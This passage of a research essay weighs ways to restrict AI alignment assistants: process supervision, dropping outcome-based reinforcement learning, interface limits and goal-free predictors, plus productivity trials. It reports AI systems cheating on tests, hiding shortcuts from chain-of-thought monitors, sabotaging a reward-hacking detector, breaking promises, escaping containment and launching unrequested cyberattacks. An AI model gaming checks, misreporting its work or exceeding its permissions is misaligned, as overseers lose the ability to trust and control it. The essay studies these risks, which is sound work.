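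Overseers may also reject good steps, because researchers sometimes try things on a hunch and see only afterwards why they were good ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reviewers' scores for ideas were a poor guide to how the ideas turned out. Those scores are close to what MONA would use as a reward, so an assistant trained on them might learn to propose ideas that reviewers like but that work poorly in practice.

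There are several possible answers. An overseer can approve an experiment because it needs few resources and is informative, without expecting it to succeed. Recognising a good plan is also often easier than inventing one, so an assistant could still surpass its overseer. In the grid experiment, even a very unreliable overseer could produce good behaviour without cheating if rewards flowed back over a suitable number of steps. Overseers could also consult experts or a prediction market, but in the loan experiment, market traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so reward the trick.

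This objection is stronger when researchers can get results quickly. A benchmark can test a cure for sycophancy within an hour, so relying on foresight throws away good information. But when researchers want to know whether a powerful model is safe to release, they may have no result to learn from until it is too late, which leaves them only foresight, however unreliable it is.

### Problems that don't divide neatly

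Ought's approach depends on someone knowing how to divide the problem. That is easy for a double-blind trial, because scientists agreed long ago on what the term means, but it is much harder to list the sub-questions whose answers would add up to a new theory of how models acquire goals. Uesato and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with computer chips. A program can learn to lay out a chip from measurements of its area and power use, but supervising the process would require detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

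Even when a problem can be divided, correct parts may not add up to a correct conclusion. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, host Nathan Labenz wondered whether good judgement involves something beyond the individual steps, which a breakdown would miss. Stuhlmüller finds current models surprisingly unhelpful with his own company's strategy, even when they can look up all the relevant facts. Elicit's move from a fixed sequence of steps to flexible agents also suggests that a breakdown written in advance was too limiting for much real research.

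Stuhlmüller and Byun originally answered that an AI system could also learn to divide the problem, and that people could check how it did so. MONA depends less on division. Its steps can be long, and the assistant can reason in any way within a step, provided that the overseer can judge the output. This leaves more room for insight, but it gives up Ought's hope of understanding each small piece of the system.

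### Reasoning that the checker doesn't see

A model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, and that this matters most where a model might deceive. Rewarding written reasoning that looks good to a checker could make this mismatch worse.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean that the model took fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

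This is a serious problem for process supervision if the steps are a model's thoughts, as in the mathematics experiments, but less so if they are actions. Developers could reward an assistant for its proposed experiment, its code or its stated conclusion without grading its private reasoning, so that a monitor can still learn something from that reasoning. MONA would allow this. However, an assistant could hide a trick within a single step and might never mention it in its private reasoning.

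Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Changing only the rewards used in later training would probably not remove it. Assistants based on stronger pretrained models may therefore leave less written reasoning to check.

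Stuhlmüller suggests relying more on records of what a model did. If an assistant describes a paper's conclusions but the log shows that it never opened the methods section, a reviewer knows that it skipped something important, whatever it wrote about its reasoning. The same check would work on an alignment experiment, where a log can show which data an assistant used and which tests it ran, but not why it chose those tests.

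## What is lost without reinforcement learning on results?

Process supervision still trains an assistant on rewards, and somebody has to judge each step. A simpler restriction is to leave out outcome-based reinforcement learning. The assistant could still write code, run experiments and read the results, but it would never have been rewarded for good results during training. Developers would remove one suspected source of unintended goals but also give up a method that has greatly improved models at mathematics and coding.

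### How a model learns from results

In reinforcement learning on results, developers give a pretrained model problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several complete attempts at each problem, and the program scores them. Developers then update the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long reasoning before they answer, so people call them reasoning models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that because the attempts are the model's own, it can find a strategy that no human example contains.

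A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward of all the attempts

GRPO usually also divides this by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an assistant has to write a program that measures how often a model gives in to its users. Three tests run the program on small data files and expect the answers 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80. The assistant makes eight attempts. Two are correct, five have bugs, and one cheats by recognising the three files and returning the expected numbers without measuring anything. The three attempts that pass get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.375. Each passing attempt has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.625, so the update encourages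 the cheat exactly as much as each correct program.

Harder problems make this worse. If seven honest attempts fail and the cheating one passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.875, so the update now reinforces only that attempt. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A habit can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small simulation that rewarded actions for their quality, and a separate trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread, so this training can only amplify behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally.

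### Why penalties may not be enough

Penalising cheating can still leave disguised cheating with a higher average score than honest work. Suppose passing the tests scores 1 and the cheat always passes, but a monitor catches 30% of cheats and scores them −1. Cheating then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so honest work scores higher on any task that the assistant solves more than 40% of the time. If the assistant finds a disguise that cuts detection to 5%, cheating averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and honest work scores higher only on tasks that the assistant solves more than 90% of the time.

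*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Bengio, Metger and Baum, 2026) uses an incentive analysis to argue that an agent will learn to treat safety rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what its developers want. Separate training on good behaviour may not help, because an agent that can recognise this training could learn to follow the rules only during it. A better monitor makes cheating harder, but more training makes the agent better at evading the monitor.

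*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) found, in a simple mathematical model, that a penalty can restore honest effort on tasks that a system is confident it can solve. On unsolvable tasks, where honest work earns nothing, a penalty prevents concealed cheating only if detection is almost certain, assuming that cheating and hiding it are easy. Hochberg suggests also rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved. This is sensible, but somebody would have to check the reports, and the reward would have to be the right size. In the example above, a report would have to earn more than 0.90 to beat disguised cheating, and the assistant would then do better by giving up on any task it solves less than 90% of the time.

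### From cheating to scheming

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio tries to explain a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks that nobody had requested. In his account, reinforcement learning teaches a network to choose actions for their effects, and it keeps doing so after training ends, as if rewards were still coming. Larger models that train for longer get better at finding such actions. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so an agent might pursue both even though nobody ever rewarded it for either. Bengio presents these as hypotheses, but argues that if they are right, the misbehaviour could get worse as models improve, unless developers rethink how they train the most advanced ones.

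Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an observer can see, such as a model's output or its effects. A penalty for lying is then indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. Because no observer catches everything, over time the rewards consistently support only the rule "don't get caught". Byrnes notes that training may not settle on plain honesty just because it is the simpler rule, since game-playing programs easily learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He also doubts that tempting a model to misbehave and punishing it would help, since the model could learn to recognise traps.

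Byrnes admits the argument isn't conclusive, because training rarely finds the best possible strategy. He applies it to language models only if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning, and in 2025 he thought most of their ability still came from pretraining. So the argument gives more reason to worry about where this training is heading than about any existing model.

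Some researchers would rather not use models trained with reinforcement learning on results for alignment research, because an assistant that has learned to satisfy checkers would be working on questions where the checking is poor.

### Does learned cheating spread?

The best-known test comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments where those tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and faked good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Such sabotage is close to the danger that the restrictions on alignment assistants are meant to prevent.

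*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a more recent model called Hacker-Opus, which was trained with rewards for cheating. It took part in unauthorised cyberattacks in each of the researchers' simulations of recent incidents, while the version from before this training never did. Ordinary alignment tests barely distinguished Hacker-Opus from a well-behaved model, so a developer who trained a model like it by accident might not notice.

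Both experiments deliberately provided plenty of opportunities to cheat, and other results are less alarming. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without the documents, but didn't become seriously misaligned. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic study with open models, the models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found ways to stop the spread, such as telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. So the harm seems to depend partly on what cheating implies to the model about the kind of assistant it is, and developers can influence that without giving up the training.

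*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an ordinary reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores the model) rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

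| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tasks about style, beliefs about the grader also mattered more as training went on, while the model's sensitivity to users' and developers' preferences changed comparatively little. These versions had no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. But comparing them shows that the change happened during this training, which tests on finished models can't show.

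A model that reasons about how it will be graded might also start to reason about how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe this in ordinary test transcripts of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Although nothing in the tests mentioned training, the model occasionally reasoned that acting badly now might reinforce bad behaviour in later models, and took this into account when deciding what to do. GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess, from reading many transcripts, is that this grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning, but they haven't tested this on earlier versions of the model.

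### How often current models cheat

Developers often measure cheating with coding tasks that have no honest solution. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for that model and 45% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model.) With instructions not to cheat, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished similar tasks in 29% of attempts.

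Cheating in ordinary use seems to be far rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. All of these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. This is reassuring about how a present-day assistant typically behaves, though the figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

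Some cheating also comes from unclear instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated, in 88% of attempts overall. After the researchers added one sentence specifying which should take priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and the models reported the conflict in 279. Adding a sentence sacrifices much less than giving up a whole method of training, but it works only for conflicts that someone has anticipated.

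Lower cheating rates in newer models are harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one task, adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misreported numbers in its own solutions, which at first made its cheating look like a mistake by the grader. Its honesty in tests may therefore be a poor guide to its honesty in research.

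None of these rates isolates the effect of outcome-based training, because a finished model has been through several kinds of training. The o3 and Hacker-Opus experiments are better evidence about the cause.

### What the training adds

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is still the clearest demonstration in mathematics of what reinforcement learning on results adds. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for giving correct answers and following a set format, with no worked examples to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

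Developers still get large gains after pretraining. *实测GLM-5.3* (August 2026), from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and that Zhipu credits all the improvement to later training, much of it reinforcement learning. If Højmark and Newman are right, the training that improved GLM-5.3 also taught it to reason about its own updates.

The evidence from research tasks is more mixed. In *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models wrote programs to look for resonances, which are signs of short-lived particles in collision data. An evolutionary search first found useful pieces of code, and reinforcement learning then made the model use them more often. Most of the gain came on data that contained no resonance, where scores rose from 0.64 to 0.94. Scores rose only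 from 0.20 to 0.26 with one resonance and didn't improve with two. A smaller model improved its score on the practice data during the search, but its programs did no better than a trivial answer on hidden data.

### New ability, or more reliable ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

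pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A pretrained model might solve an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 5%. After outcome-based training, it might solve the easy problem in 90% of attempts but never solve the hard one.

| Average over both problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 69% | 50% |
| pass@100 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt the trained model is much better. With ten or more, the pretrained model overtakes it.

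*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their pretrained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the pretrained versions solved more when allowed many. The pretrained models could already produce most of the trained models' correct solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made existing reasoning more frequent and narrowed its range.

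There have been two main replies. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct numerical answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only solutions whose reasoning was also sound, the trained model did better than the starting model at every number of attempts they tried. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems, particularly logic puzzles, that the starting model had failed however many times it tried. Both replies seem fair, and together they suggest that short training mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while long training can enable it to solve new ones.

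A drawback of reinforcement learning on results, however, is that it reduces the variety of a model's approaches. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes the training with equations like those biologists use for competing species, in which above-average approaches displace the others. Si and colleagues saw this narrowing when they rewarded a model for the results of its research ideas. An assistant that proposes hypotheses may therefore lose little without this training, and could even benefit.

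For coding tasks, a developer could replace some of the training with repeated attempts. A pretrained model that succeeds 30% of the time needs seven attempts to have a better than 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 45. Repeated attempts take more computing and require some way to pick out the good one. In the collider study, choosing the best of 32 attempts would have raised the average score to 0.683, close to what leading models achieved without special training, but only if the chooser could see the hidden scores. Picking attempts by their test results may also select an attempt that cheats, although it doesn't teach the model to cheat more often.

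Even if reinforcement learning on results only makes an agent more reliable, the difference can be large. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step experiment about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the experiment about 82% of the time. If nobody can check the steps separately, a small gain in reliability per step can determine whether the agent finishes the experiment.

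### Using a pretrained model alone

The most direct substitute for a model trained on results is a pretrained model with good instructions and examples in its prompt. Among the six steps of an alignment project, performance would probably drop most in writing code, because outcome-based training has helped most where a program can check the answer. It would drop less in judging what a result shows about safety, because that judgment rarely has a correct answer to reward.

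A pretrained model may still have goals of a kind, if Bengio is right that imitating human text passes on drives such as self-preservation. Byrnes thinks pretraining gives models a tendency to behave well, which reinforcement learning gradually wears away. The two views are partly compatible, because a model could pick up both decency and self-preservation from people. But Byrnes's view makes a pretrained assistant look fairly safe, whereas Bengio would also change how it learns from text.

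### Imitating expert work

Developers could also give a model new abilities by training it on records of good research, such as experts' code, laboratory notes and decisions. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

The biggest loss would probably be in running experiments. An assistant trained by imitation learns from records of what experts did in the situations they got into, but it will make different mistakes. After a few of these it may be in a situation that no record covers. With outcome-based training it would have practised recovering from its own errors. Published work makes the problem worse because it leaves out most failed attempts. Imitation is also a poor way to learn approaches that no expert has tried.

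The choice of examples matters for safety. Training a model on its own successful solutions rewards results indirectly, even though it resembles imitation, and Uesato and colleagues classed it as outcome-based. Training on solutions from another company's reasoning model might pass on that model's habits. Ordinary imitation can also cause misbehaviour to spread. In the 2025 experiment that first drew attention to this problem, models that had learned to imitate insecure code went on to give malicious advice and claim that humans should be enslaved. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, so leaving out rewards for results would not have prevented this, though careful selection of the examples might have.

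### Learning from expert comments

Experts can judge work that no program can check, but they can't review hundreds of thousands of attempts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to use less of their time. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an alignment project and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the human expert, writing detailed comments and scoring each plan.

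Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 18 points out of 100, but took on the order of 100,000 reviews. Ye and Benton then trained a weaker model to imitate the expert's reviews and used it as the grader, updating it regularly with new comments. This achieved the full gain with a tenth of the reviews. At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews would still take a person about 1,700 hours. Using the comments only to improve the written instructions, without changing the model's weights, gave a quarter of the gain.

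These results suggest that an assistant could learn to design experiments from comments alone. It would probably be weakest at judging what an experiment shows about safety, because experts' judgement is least reliable there and no later test corrects it. Nobody ran the experiments, so the scores measured only how good the plans looked to the expert.

This substitute is still reinforcement learning, but the reward is a grader's opinion instead of a test result. It keeps much of the incentive that worries Bengio, because a model can flatter or deceive whoever rates it. Ye and Benton saw a mild version of this problem. When they trained a model against a weak grader for too long, the grader's scores kept rising while the expert's scores began to fall.

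## Is limiting what an AI can do enough, or must it be trained differently?

There are two ways to build an assistant that only answers questions. Developers can take a model trained as an agent and remove its tools, memory and network connection, or they can train a model that has no goals. Users might not notice any difference, but the first assistant would keep whatever goals it picked up in training, and connecting the second to tools could turn it into an agent.

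Training and interface are separate choices, so there are four combinations.

| | It can only answer | It can act |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as an agent | A coding agent cut down to a text window | An automated alignment researcher that writes code and runs experiments |
| Trained without goals | The Scientist AI Predictor, which returns a probability | The same Predictor inside a loop of code that asks which action would work and then takes it |

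### Three parts of agency

The 2025 Scientist AI paper divides agency into three parts (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence), which help to compare limiting what an AI can do with training it differently. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move and so has no affordances, however intelligent. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

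Even a simple classifier can have a preference in this sense. Suppose a model estimates whether experiments are dangerous, and half of the experiments of a certain kind are. If training scores the model only on how probable it made the correct label, its best answer is 50%. If its developers give dangerous examples twice the weight, its best answer becomes

(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 67%

This may be a sensible preference for a safety check, but the answer is no longer an honest probability.

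According to the paper, removing any one of the three should prevent most of the danger. Developers can't remove an assistant's affordances completely, because it has to be able to answer, and the paper acknowledges that even a system confined to a sealed computer can act through the people who operate it. Goal-directedness could in principle fall to zero, so the proposal concentrates on training and limits affordances as a second line of defence.

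Developers could limit an AI's intelligence by building narrow systems with knowledge of only one field. Bengio and colleagues think such systems might be enough for much of science, at least for now. Narrow systems seem a poor fit for alignment research, which often requires understanding how models might deceive people or escape monitoring.

### What an interface limit achieves

An interface limit works immediately on existing models and doesn't require a new training method. A model without tools can't delete files, send messages or start a training run. Somebody has to read its answer and decide what to do, which gives people a chance to notice a mistake. Developers can also tighten or loosen the limit for each task.

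Limiting an assistant to text output gives less protection the more information its answers can contain. A yes or no carries one bit, so 20 such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities (2^20). A probability rounded to a whole percentage carries at most 6.7 bits. A 500-line program carries far more, and if a researcher runs it without reading it, the model has in effect acted on the world. Allowing only text output is therefore a fairly weak limit on an assistant that writes code.

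The limit also leaves the model's weights unchanged. If rewarding the model for results has given it an unintended goal, it can still choose answers that serve that goal. Removing its memory stops it from keeping notes between conversations, but the same weights produce the same tendencies in each one.

The model may also learn a lot about its situation from the question itself. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking questions that don't mention the AI system, or asking about an imaginary world in which its answer has no effect. Alignment researchers would find the first suggestion hard to follow, because many of their questions are about systems much like the one they are asking.

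### OpenAI takes its training offline

OpenAI's changes in autumn 2026 are a current example of an interface limit and its drawbacks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second halt in three months. OpenAI had also just disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents found public information and posted it elsewhere online.

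Training has resumed without live internet access, and models now work with a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training, and describes using the company's strongest models to look for weaknesses in the new containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

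The pause lasted 11 days, but the disruption extended beyond it. In August, after the first halt, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of workloads to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the halt had interrupted alignment research too. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says the later pause hurt its competitive position and argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Using a stored copy of the web probably has a lasting drawback too, since the copy goes out of date and gives a model no practice with live services.

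This limit restricts what models can reach during training, but not how they learn. OpenAI still trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, so a model could acquire the same unintended goals offline and keep them after release, when people use it in less restricted settings. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* does call for structured safety documentation before any such training run continues.

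OpenAI does not rely on isolation alone either. In July, its models were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves. OpenAI now also monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Containment has to hold against the model inside it, so developers have to keep testing the containment as their models improve.

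### Training "within the box"

Earlier oracle proposals tried to contain a finished system, which may already have preferences that conflict with its confinement. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train their system "within the box".

OpenAI now trains its models in an isolated environment, but they can still take actions there and earn rewards for the results. A model can learn to prefer certain results this way even if the websites it uses are only stored copies. The Predictor's main restriction is instead the consequence-invariance rule, under which nothing its answers caused would affect its training.

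In 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered whether a system trained this way might still behave like a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated world. They gave several reasons to think it wouldn't, including that it has no reward to pursue and keeps no memory between questions. Their case is plausible but still theoretical. Nobody has trained a full-scale Predictor, and the safety theorem depends on unmeasured quantities, whereas OpenAI's containment is already in use.

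LawZero acknowledges that a model trained without goals can still affect people through its answers. But the Predictor is supposed to have only one correct answer to each question, which would leave it no room to choose an answer for its effects. A model trained as an agent could choose among many answers that would all satisfy the user.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are one exception to this, and questions with impossible premises are another. The probability of y given x is

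P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

If x is impossible, this is 0 divided by 0, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system refuse such questions, as well as questions whose premise is extremely improbable, especially if harm could result. Such refusals could be inconvenient for alignment researchers, who often ask about situations that have never occurred.

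### How a loop of code creates an agent

A model that only answers questions can become part of an agent if someone puts it in a loop. Ordinary program code would do the following:

1. Write down a goal and a description of the current situation.
2. List some possible actions and ask the model how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability, using a tool.
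4. Add the result to the description and go back to step 2.

Suppose a researcher sets the goal of raising a model's score on a sycophancy test above 0.9. The Predictor might give these invented probabilities:

| Possible action | The score rises above 0.9 | The score rises above 0.9 and the test stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on answers it gave when no user had voiced an opinion | 35% | 35% |
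| Make the test easier | 80% | 0% |
| Collect more examples of the current kind | 20% | 20% |

If the code queries the Predictor only about the score, it will make the test easier. The Predictor has answered every question honestly and has no preference for an easier test. The goal that the researcher wrote and the rule of always taking the highest number together produce reward hacking, even without any reward in training.

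In the loop, the growing description in step 4 also serves as the memory that the Predictor lacks, and the tools provide the affordances that the design removed. An ordinary pretrained language model works in much the same way. As Bengio and colleagues point out, code can include a goal in the text at each step, and the model will write what a person with that goal would probably have written.

Existing agents already run on loops of this kind, so a developer would have little to build. A developer might also add one with good intentions. Google's Co-Scientist team, for example, has suggested connecting the system to automated laboratories. Training without goals therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant will remain an oracle. A developer that wanted an oracle would also need a rule against adding the loop and a way to enforce it.

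### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Bengio, who plans to build such an agent, told 80,000 Hours that his presentations had focused too much on predictors without goals, when people are demanding and building agents. He believes his agent can have the same kind of safety guarantees as the Predictor. Wiblin said the lack of agency had been the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently.

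The agent would start from a question like the one in the table's last column. Bengio would ask for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the sycophancy example, the safety goal rules out changing the test, but only because someone thought to include the test in it.

Searching through many actions also makes rare errors matter more. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves 1 in every 10,000 harmful actions, and that its errors are independent. If the agent considers 100 harmful actions, the chance that the Predictor approves at least one is

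1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 1%

With 100,000 harmful actions, it is more than 99.99%. If a wrongly approved action also looks like the best way to achieve the goal, the agent will choose it.

Bengio proposes training the agent's choices and its harm estimates together to reduce this problem. He would also have the system estimate the uncertainty in each answer and reject any question where the uncertainty is too high. For example, it would reject an action with an estimated 1% chance of harm if its uncertainty range ran from 0% to 40%. This should catch many errors, but an agent that searches widely enough may still find cases where the Predictor is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

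An agent built this way would keep some of the benefits of the original restriction. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to follow explicit rules that people can audit, so the agent's goals would be readable in its code and instructions. If the Predictor has no hidden goals, people who inspect the scaffold would see all of the agent's goals, which nobody can do with an agent whose goals formed during training.

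However, the agent would no longer be an oracle. It would act without waiting for a person, unless it was programmed to ask for approval. It would also need a safe default action, because refusing to answer would not be enough when an agent is halfway through a task. A goal that people can read may still be a bad one. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking the system for action plans could bring back the dangers of reward maximisation, even without a reward.

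Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions with the world would bring back the pressure their design is meant to remove. The paper's theorem does not cover agents like the one Bengio describes, but he says he would train the agent "in a modified way" that provides the same kind of guarantees. Once he publishes that training method, the most important thing to check is probably whether it can avoid learning from the results of the agent's own actions.

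Like the Predictor's theorem, the agent's guarantees would not cover deliberate misuse. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the agent to fend for itself, and Bengio told Wiblin that this would be just as dangerous. He thinks preventing it will take international agreements as well as technical work.

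## How much faster do people work with AI assistance?

If a restriction leaves people in charge of a project, the project's speed depends on how much the assistant helps them. Nobody appears to have timed alignment researchers working with a restricted assistant. The closest evidence comes from programmers and scientists who use ordinary AI tools. Randomised trials of experienced programmers have found effects ranging from a slowdown to a modest speedup, while users usually report much larger speedups. Measurements from late 2026 suggest the newest tools help considerably more than those of 2025.

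Speedup here means the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2 means people work twice as fast, and anything below 1 is a slowdown.

### Early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers

The best-known trial comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

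Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. With this task-level randomisation, every developer works under both conditions, so a fast developer doesn't distort the comparison, and chance spreads the hard tasks roughly evenly. The developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, so AI couldn't look productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Earlier studies that counted lines or contributions had this weakness.

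The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. For those they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without) − 1

and estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, which is a speedup of 1/1.19 ≈ 0.84. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the estimate corrects for that.)

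The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were wrong too, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times.

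Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for and reviewing output, or showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they already knew well, and they said the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about their projects.

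Other kinds of programming gave a very different result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, took 56% less time, a speedup of about 2.3 times. But the task was small and self-contained, and Becker and colleagues note that it probably resembled a lot of the model's training data.

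Sixteen developers is also a small sample. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumed that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the result of a repeat trial could be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The 19% figure is best read as a measurement of early-2025 tools in a setting that suited them badly. One of the developers wrote afterwards, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that a slowdown had been believable at the time but no longer was, because the models had improved so much.

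### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
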